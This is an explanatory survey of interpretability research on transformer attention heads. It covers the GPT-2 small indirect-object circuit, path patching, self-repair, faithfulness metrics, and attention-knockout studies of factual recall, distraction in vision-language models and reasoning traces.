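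*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence from few-shot tasks by testing SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on mixed speech and text. The prompts paired written sentences with recordings of them, and the model had to produce speech for a new sentence. One example clearly improved its performance, even when the example shared no words with the new sentence. The model also partly imitated the speaking rate of the examples, but not their pitch range.

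Ablating the top induction heads completely removed the model's in-context learning. This extends the link between induction heads and few-shot learning to a task with text input and sound output. But unless the ablated heads all had low function-vector scores, either induction or function vectors could explain the result.

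## Tracing one answer to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small

Induction heads can also be parts of a larger mechanism. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one such mechanism through GPT-2 small. They gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where it should predict the indirect object, *Mary*, and not the subject, *John*. They generated the prompts for this task, which they call indirect object identification, from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

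The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes *Mary* about 35 times as likely as *John*. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of sentences.

The researchers attributed most of this behavior to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that performs a task. The circuit's 26 heads together find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other. At least six of these heads make the name they attend to less likely, so it would be a mistake to read their attention patterns as support for that name.

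### Scoring heads by the names they favor

Direct logit attribution gives a first estimate of which heads matter. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of its output at the last position, $h$, with the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors:

$$\text{DLA}(h) = h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for *Mary* and (1, −1) for *John*. Their difference is (1, 2), and three heads might score as follows:

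| Head | Output | Added to *Mary* | Added to *John* | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | (2, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Head B raises both names equally, so it may help the model predict a name but doesn't help it choose between them. Head C works against the right answer. The example leaves out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the residual vector before the unembedding.

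Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, and it can also overstate a head's contribution. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which heads in the third layer erase about 90 percent of what one first-layer head writes. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credited the first-layer head with favoring *bottom* over *top*. This score stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it cannot reflect information the head took from the sentence. They recommend checking such scores with interventions.

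### Path patching

Wang and colleagues' main intervention was path patching, which changes what one head sends to one receiver and leaves the head's other connections alone. It requires a second sentence without the relevant information. They replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but has no repeated name. To test how a sender affects a receiver, such as the query of a later head, they followed these steps:

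1. Run the model on both sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the feedforward layers recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

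The resulting drop in logit difference measures how much the answer depends on that connection. If the experimenter simply replaced the sender's output, every later head that reads from it would change too.

The final residual vector can also be the receiver, in which case the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then worked backward, testing at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had just found.

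### From the repeated name to the answer

The table lists the heads in the order they act. The name 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Type | Heads | Attend from | Attend mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | *went* | first *John* | Record that *went* follows *John* |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second *John* | first *John* | Signal the repetition and its location |
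| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second *John* | *went* | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | *to* | second *John* | Steer name movers away from *John* |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | *to* | *Mary* | Raise *Mary* |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | *to* | *Mary* | Lower *Mary* |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9–11 | *to* | varies | Replace missing name movers |

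The attention patterns of the duplicate-token heads suggested that they detect repetition. On random tokens written twice, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test, although in ordinary text it attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name.

Path patching showed that heads 5.5 and 6.9, which pass the usual tests for induction heads, affect the answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads. The induction heads attend to *went*, and this pattern alone might suggest instead that they make the model more likely to predict *went*. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads through their own keys at *went*. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through their queries, so the induction heads use K-composition here.

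To identify the signal, the researchers patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from other sentences. When the location of the first *John* differed, this reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When only the names differed, the effect was less than 8 percent as large. These heads therefore mainly pass on a pointer to the first *John*. How induction heads produce this pointer remains unexplained.

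The S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on the second *John*, but their output works against predicting *John*. When Wang and colleagues path-patched all four heads into the queries of the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*. The S-inhibition heads thus collect information about the first *John* from the position of the second, although their attention patterns show a strong link only to the second.

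They send two signals, the location of the first *John* and the identity of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences where one or both differed. The resulting logit difference is approximately

$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original location and −1 if the signal points to *Mary*'s location instead. Similarly, $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for *Mary*. Reversing only the identity left a difference of 1.77, but reversing only the location brought it to −0.99. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model favored *John* almost as strongly as it had favored *Mary*.

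For the name movers, the attention pattern and the interventions are consistent. These heads put an average weight of 0.59 on *Mary*, and patching their direct paths to the logits caused a large drop. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed many names through each head's OV circuit and found the same name among the top five resulting logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

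*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) later tested whether heads of the same type are interchangeable by swapping the QK or OV weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The published groups had a silhouette score of 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. A positive score means that heads are on average more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group, so the result supports the grouping but doesn't suggest sharp boundaries. The paper's agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, also reproduced part of the published account, but this is weaker evidence because Claude could list the circuit's heads from memory.

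### Heads that attend to the right name and lower its score

Attending to a token does not always raise its logit. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to *Mary* much as the name movers do, but their OV circuits lower the logit of the name they attend to. Patching their direct paths to the logits therefore raises the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident in case they are wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict *love*, and suppressing it makes *war* more likely.

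Both circuits of the head fit this description. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, the head gave its highest attention score to that same token for about 96 percent of the vocabulary. For 85 percent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

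A strong line from *to* to *Mary* in head 10.7 is therefore a sign that the model favors *Mary*, even though the head makes that prediction less likely. The name movers come first, and their output causes the negative head to attend to *Mary*.

The two negative heads also partly compensate for each other. With all heads outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference was 3.10. Removing 11.10 raised it only to 3.13 and 10.7 only to 3.27, but removing both raised it to 4.07. McDougall and colleagues explain that once one head has suppressed a word, the other has less to suppress, so when one is missing, the other suppresses more.

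### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues saw a larger effect of this kind when they knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though the name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads.

Other heads had compensated for the knockout. Eight of them, the backup name movers, had contributed little before it and more afterward. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two attended to both names and copied both, and two attended more to *John*.

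McDougall and colleagues found two mechanisms behind the compensation. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend more to *Mary* and raise its logit. Negative heads suppress names that earlier heads promote, so they suppress *Mary* less when no earlier head promotes it. The negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. This part of the recovery matches Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's explanation of their own ablations, that components that had been suppressing an answer suppressed it less.

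Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text removes nearly all of that, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and ablation alone would understate the head's direct effect by more than half.

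Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from the normalization step before the unembedding. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, and normalization then scales up what is left, including other components' contributions to the same token.

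Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model. But Rushing and Nanda also found this self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Self-repair also makes it harder to define a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation between whole attention layers and asks whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the components that would replace it if it were removed.

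### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, a circuit could perform well and still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore evaluated their circuit on three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit $C$ is knocked out, and let $M$ be the full model.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's, is small. For the 26-head circuit the gap was 0.46, so it kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the negative heads, the backup heads and some of the others had a smaller gap, 0.1, even though it left out heads that affect the answer.

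Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them is faithful. But removing that mechanism from both makes the circuit fail while the model still succeeds. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of heads this way. When they removed random subsets or whole types of heads, the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the model was small. But a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The subsets it found mixed several types of heads and had no obvious interpretation.

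Minimality requires every head to make a difference in at least one setting. For each head $v$, there must be some set of other heads $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, which is a low threshold. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 had the smallest effect, changing it by 0.04.

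The circuit also leaves out feedforward layers. Knocking out any one of them except the first had little effect, but knocking out all of them except the first brought the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

If the model rules out *John* because the name is repeated, as this account holds, then repeating *Mary* should cause more errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of cases where the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the inserted sentence mentioned *John* instead, the share was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

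### How the faithfulness score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got very different results. The original test knocked out whole heads, but the circuit also specifies which connections between heads matter. When Miller and colleagues knocked out every connection outside the circuit, at the token positions it specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored *Mary* more strongly than the full model did. This is worrying because this test comes closest to testing what Wang and colleagues claimed.

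Other choices also changed the score. It fell when the researchers used outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at all positions instead of only those outside the circuit. It was higher for sentences that name *John* before *Mary*.

The circuit's score even depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 85 percent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second, and some individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

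Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the circuit's task. Replacing outputs with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Setting outputs to zero removes that information, so a circuit would also need the heads that supply it. The 87 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of the mechanism Wang and colleagues explained. This problem affects the evidence for individual links less, because that evidence comes from separate path-patching experiments, though those also depend on the choice of replacement sentence.

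### Other models and failed prompts

Parts of the mechanism seem to exist in other models. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traced credit for the answer backward through queries, keys and values without intervening on the model. In GPT-2 small, this method recovered the three connections between head types that Wang and colleagues had described. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the first *John* kept its credit while the second lost it, as we would expect if these models also detect duplicates.

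*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares the internal directions that control the choice of name in six models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. After removing the effects of the task and the templates, the leading correlation across all 15 pairs of models was 0.65, versus 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. This suggests shared internal structure, but it doesn't show that the models have the same types of heads.

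Head labels based on attention patterns also need rechecking in each model. An earlier study called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested how many heads the task depends on in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the logit difference had fallen by 80 percent.

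| Model | Intact logit difference | Layer of most important head | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads and so makes large models easier to study, but the evidence is thin. Removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts six or seven Qwen heads at once, so it is a larger intervention than removing one Pythia head. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in the first layer, and removing that layer's attention also nearly eliminated the models' ability to recall facts. The head may therefore do general processing that most tasks need. That would resemble GPT-2's first feedforward layer, whose removal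 reverses the model's preference between the names. Venkatesh's control for the name task removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out general processing. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two model families differ in training data. The experiments didn't examine what each head does, so they don't show whether either family uses the same steps as GPT-2 small.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, studied prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The model succeeded on 79.7 percent of their 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys", but on only 7.5 percent of the others. Failure was most strongly associated with an internal feature related to cryptographic keys, which suggested that the word's other meaning had disrupted the task. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7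 to 4.4 percent. When the researchers generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the model still failed on "the keys", but a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time.

The 79.7 percent can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 99.3 percent because the two studies defined success differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the model generated the right name, while Wang and colleagues counted one whenever the right name had a higher logit than the other name. "The keys to" often continues with *the*, as in "the keys to the car", and the stricter scoring would count that as a failure even if the model ranked *Mary* above *John*. Comparing the two names' logits on the 45 prompts would show whether the circuit had failed at all.

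## Blocking attention to find where facts travel

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by changing what one head sends to another. Attention knockout instead stops one token position from attending to another, in every head of several neighboring layers, and measures how much this degrades the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models recall facts, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with *Apple*. In the two models they tested, the last position depended first on the words that express the relation and then, in later layers, on the subject.

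### How blocking changes the weights

The causal mask adds $-\infty$ to the scores of later positions, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. A knockout adds more such entries to the mask $M$. To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$ in layer $\ell$, the experimenter sets

$$M^{\ell,h}_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

and then measures the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer.

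The other tokens receive the blocked attention. If the blocked tokens held a share $a$ of a head's attention, the softmax divides every remaining weight by $1-a$. Here is a made-up head that writes to the last position of the example:

| Blocked | *Beats* | *Music* | *is* | *owned* | *by* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| *Music* | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
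| *Beats* and *Music* | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Blocking *Music* multiplies the other weights by 2.5. Blocking the whole subject multiplies them by 5, so the head adds five times as much from *owned* as before.

Let $\bar v_B$ be the attention-weighted average of the vectors that the OV circuit produces from the blocked tokens, and $\bar v_R$ the same average for the rest. The knockout changes the head's output from $a\bar v_B + (1-a)\bar v_R$ to $\bar v_R$, a difference of $a(\bar v_R - \bar v_B)$. This removes information from the blocked tokens and adds more from the others, and either change could affect the answer. Setting the blocked tokens' value vectors to zero would remove only their contribution, changing the output by $-a\bar v_B$. The two interventions are close only when $\bar v_R$ is small, for instance when most of the remaining attention falls on an attention sink, although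 Geva and colleagues describe them as having the same blocking effect.

### The CounterFact test

The queries came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements linking a subject to an attribute through a relation. Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers). They blocked the last position from attending to the subject, the other words or itself in a window of layers centered on each layer in turn. The window covered 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J.

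Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The order of these layers was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence.

Within the subject, the last token mattered most. GPT-2 XL usually made the same prediction when the last position in the prompt could attend to only that subject token. When the experimenters blocked that token and left another subject token open, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. This makes sense in a left-to-right model, because the last subject token is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name.

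Blocking attention to the first token of the text substantially hurt the model's predictions, whatever the token was. When Geva and colleagues left that attention unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent, and the drop from blocking the other words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. The two peaks remained, so the first token explains part of the size of the effects but not their order.

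### Three steps of recall

Geva and colleagues combined the knockouts with other tests to propose that recall happens in three steps.

First, early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To see what this vector contained, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, a method known as the logit lens, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For *Iron Man* in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half, well above the share at other positions.

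Most of this information came from feedforward layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feedforward layers at the last subject token reduced the share by about 88 percent on average, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

Second, the last position collects information about the relation. The main evidence for this step is the earlier peak in the knockout results. This evidence is less direct than it looks, because words after the subject can already contain information about the subject, and blocking attention to them would block that information too.

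Third, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention layer added at the last position and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced a match for 68.2 percent of queries, compared with 31.3 percent for feedforward layers. The rate for attention layers fell to 30.2 percent when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5 percent when they blocked attention to the other words.

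The heads did more than copy the subject vector's strongest association. When an attention layer ranked the answer first, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector itself. In 30.2 percent of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, a head's OV circuit mapped a token of the subject to the answer, such as *iPod* to *Apple*. Some of the factual knowledge therefore seems to be in the heads' own weights.

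Extraction also depended on the first step. When the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. Using early vectors for the other words reduced it less. The logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers, but this last test doesn't use it to choose what to change.

### What a knockout can establish

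A large drop shows that the prediction was sensitive to a direct connection in those layers. It doesn't show which head mattered, or whether the damage came from losing the blocked tokens or from the extra attention on the others. For example, when the last position of GPT-2 XL could attend only to the first token, the extraction rate was zero, so the first token evidently doesn't supply the answer. Blocking it may do harm largely because the attention it would have received moves to other tokens.

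A small drop is harder to interpret. Information from *Beats Music* could move to *owned* in an early layer and then to the last position, a route that stays open when attention from the last position to the subject is blocked. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to limit this, but that doesn't undo transfers in earlier layers. Other heads or layers may also supply the same information, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

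The 60 percent figure is specific to a window of nine layers. With a window of one layer, blocking the non-subject words in GPT-2 XL had no significant effect, possibly because several layers process the relation together. Larger windows produced larger drops but also disturbed the model more.

Finally, models never encounter these masks in training, so some of the damage may reflect unfamiliar internal states. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by leaving the first and current tokens visible. The first token is usually an attention sink, so a masked head should resemble an inactive head. Across six models, these two tokens received on average between 63.9 and 79.5 percent of the last position's attention before masking. However, a head that normally gives them almost no attention would still change drastically.

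The models completed prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They ranked the right answer above a wrong alternative in 92 to 97 percent of prompts without negation, but in only 45 to 58 percent of prompts with it. Blocking attention at the last position from some middle or late layer onward improved accuracy on negated prompts, which rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral 7B. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues report results from the best starting layer for each model.

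They then blocked attention in a sliding window of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14 and rose when it was around layer 17. Attention near layer 14 appears to help by bringing a representation of the negated phrase to the last position, while attention near layer 17 appears to hurt by promoting words associated with the phrase, such as *frog* for *amphibian*.

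### Recall in other models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockouts on three multilingual models. XGLM and EuroLLM are decoders like GPT-2. The third, mT5, processes the prompt with an encoder and generates the answer with a separate decoder. Each window covered 18 percent of the model's layers.

The subject mattered most in later layers in all three models, as in GPT-2 XL. The other words mattered in both early and late layers, so they did not strictly come before the subject. In XGLM, blocking them did the most harm in early layers but continued to matter until the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their effect peaked both early and late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the knockouts alone are not enough to determine how information about the relation travels.

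The third step, extracting the answer, also varied. In XGLM and EuroLLM, feedforward layers often produced the answer without an attention layer producing it first, although attention dominated for English prompts. In mT5, attention from the decoder to the encoder did most of the extraction.

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the original order by applying the logit lens to Llama 3.2 3B. For a prompt about Thailand's official religion, the last position should encode *religion* before *Buddhism*. At layer 16, the word for the relation was the top token at that position for 43.3 percent of English prompts and 32.65 percent of prompts in other languages. Correct answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21. These results agree with the second and third steps, but they show only what can be decoded at the last position, not which connections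 brought it there.

The first step may depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They zeroed the output of either the attention or the feedforward layers at the last subject token, five layers at a time. This removes everything those layers add at that position, whereas attention knockout removes only chosen connections. They then measured how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject.

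In most GPT and LLaMA models, removing early feedforward layers reduced the share of related tokens the most. In most Qwen models, removing early attention layers also caused a large drop. But LLaMA 3.2 3B behaved more like Qwen, and one DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

Another of their tests instead suggests a larger role for feedforward layers. They added noise to the subject, restored the clean vector at its last token, and then put back the corrupted output of one important layer to see how much of the recovery disappeared. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, corrupting an attention layer removed 8 percent of the recovery, while corrupting a feedforward layer removed 84 percent. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 31 and 70 percent. Choe and colleagues suspect that information can bypass a single attention layer, and they trust the five-layer test more. Their results support a larger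 role for early attention in Qwen than in most GPT and LLaMA models, but they don't show that feedforward layers matter less in Qwen.

### Images that distract a model

Vision-language models usually receive the images before the question, so image information can reach the answer directly or through the question's tokens. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) separated these routes in *Back to the Question*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one image, shown alongside five irrelevant images, and rotated the answer options so that the right one appeared once in each position. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model answered 70.7 percent of questions correctly in every rotation without the irrelevant images and 51.4 percent with them. Telling the model which image to use did not solve the problem.

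The attention weights suggested an indirect route. The last position gave more than 90 percent of its attention to text, and its attention to the question peaked at layer 14. The question tokens gave 10 to 15 percent of their attention to images, and most of that went to the distractors when five were present.

Huynh and colleagues then blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28. The table shows the effect on 2,323 questions that the model got wrong because of the distractors and on 4,118 that it still got right.

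| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else attending to distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Text after the images attending to distractors | 47% | 5% |
| Last position attending to distractors | 3% | 2% |
| Every image attending to anything before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the route from the distractors into all the later text repaired nearly half of the errors, but blocking only the direct route to the last position repaired almost none. An experimenter who tested only the last position would have concluded that the distractors hardly mattered in these layers. The attention weights are consistent with these interventions if one traces them through the question.

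The comparison with the last row is less fair because that mask, which Huynh and colleagues adapted from earlier work on separating images, also stops the relevant image from attending to the start of the prompt, where the attention sink is. Some of the damage may therefore come from redirected attention rather than from blocking the exchange of information between images.

Layers 9 to 17 accounted for most of the effect. Blocking attention from text to distractors in all 28 layers repaired 57 percent of the errors, only 10 points more than blocking it in these nine. Using the knockout as a practical remedy would require someone to identify the distractors first.

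*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* by Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examines when a model can stop attending to an image. When their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered counting questions immediately, blocking attention to the image during the answer caused no observed drop in performance, but blocking it while the model processed the question did cause one. The question's tokens had evidently already collected enough information from the image for a short answer, so the first result doesn't mean that the image was unnecessary.

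When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it also needed the image during the answer, though it relied on it less once the text contained the required details. Blocking the image could still have different effects when the text was the same. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer and blocked attention to the image from the next token on. Accuracy fell from 87 to 81 percent if the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 percent if they had not.

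They also checked whether such losses came only from disruption. They replaced the image's keys and values with those from an image that had a different correct count, rather than blocking the image. The model's answers shifted toward the new image's count when the replacement came before the model had written down the colors it needed, but not when it came after. General disruption would not favor one particular wrong number, so the model was probably still using the image's content at the earlier stage.

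### Sentences in a reasoning trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of blocking to sentences in written reasoning. They studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to ten difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half reached the wrong answer.

Their reference measure used only the model's outputs. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the final answers, counting only replacements with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

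They next looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They scored the head by the kurtosis of these values, a statistic that rises when a distribution has extreme values, so a head scored high if a few sentences received far more attention than the rest. Scores from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with scores from the other half, so this is a fairly stable property of a head.

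Receiver heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, but the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. Kurtosis also can't distinguish an informative sentence from one that happens to contain an attention sink, and Wong and colleagues found sinks far into the reasoning of a DeepSeek model of this size.

Ablation gave modest support for the idea that the highest-scoring heads have a special role. On a separate set of problems, the intact model answered 64.1 percent correctly. Removing the 512 highest-scoring heads reduced this to 27.7 percent, while removing other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3 percent. But 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's total, and removing 128 from either group made no significant difference.

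To test links between individual sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They kept the solution's text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. Because the mask covers every layer, the sentence's internal vectors cannot influence those of later tokens, even indirectly. The sentence can still affect predictions through the words of later sentences, which the model wrote when it could attend to everything. The test therefore measures what the sentence adds beyond its effect on the later text.

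The results correlated positively with the resampling measure in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Resampling is noisy and also includes effects through rewritten text, so perfect agreement would be surprising. But the correlation is still weak support for the method, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge puts the model in a situation unlike its training.

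In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, then converted the number to decimal and got 19. It eventually traced the error to the first 6, which is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. Blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model set out to check its first answer, had a strong effect on sentence 43, where it identified the discrepancy, and on sentence 66, where it explained the error. Resampling singled out sentence 13, which began the conversion to decimal and sharply raised the chance of a correct answer.

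## Heads that look up answers in long documents

Attention knockout usually blocks every head in a layer, so it doesn't show which heads carry the information. A small share of heads seem to be mainly responsible for finding the answer to a question in a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called these retrieval heads and identified them by where they attend. This method works well when the model copies the answer word for word, but it misses heads that matter when the answer depends on what the passage means.

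### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads a long text with a short, unrelated sentence, the needle, inserted into it, and must answer a question that only the needle answers. In one example, the needle is a claim that nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. Wu and colleagues checked that the models could not answer from memory, so a right answer had to come from the text.

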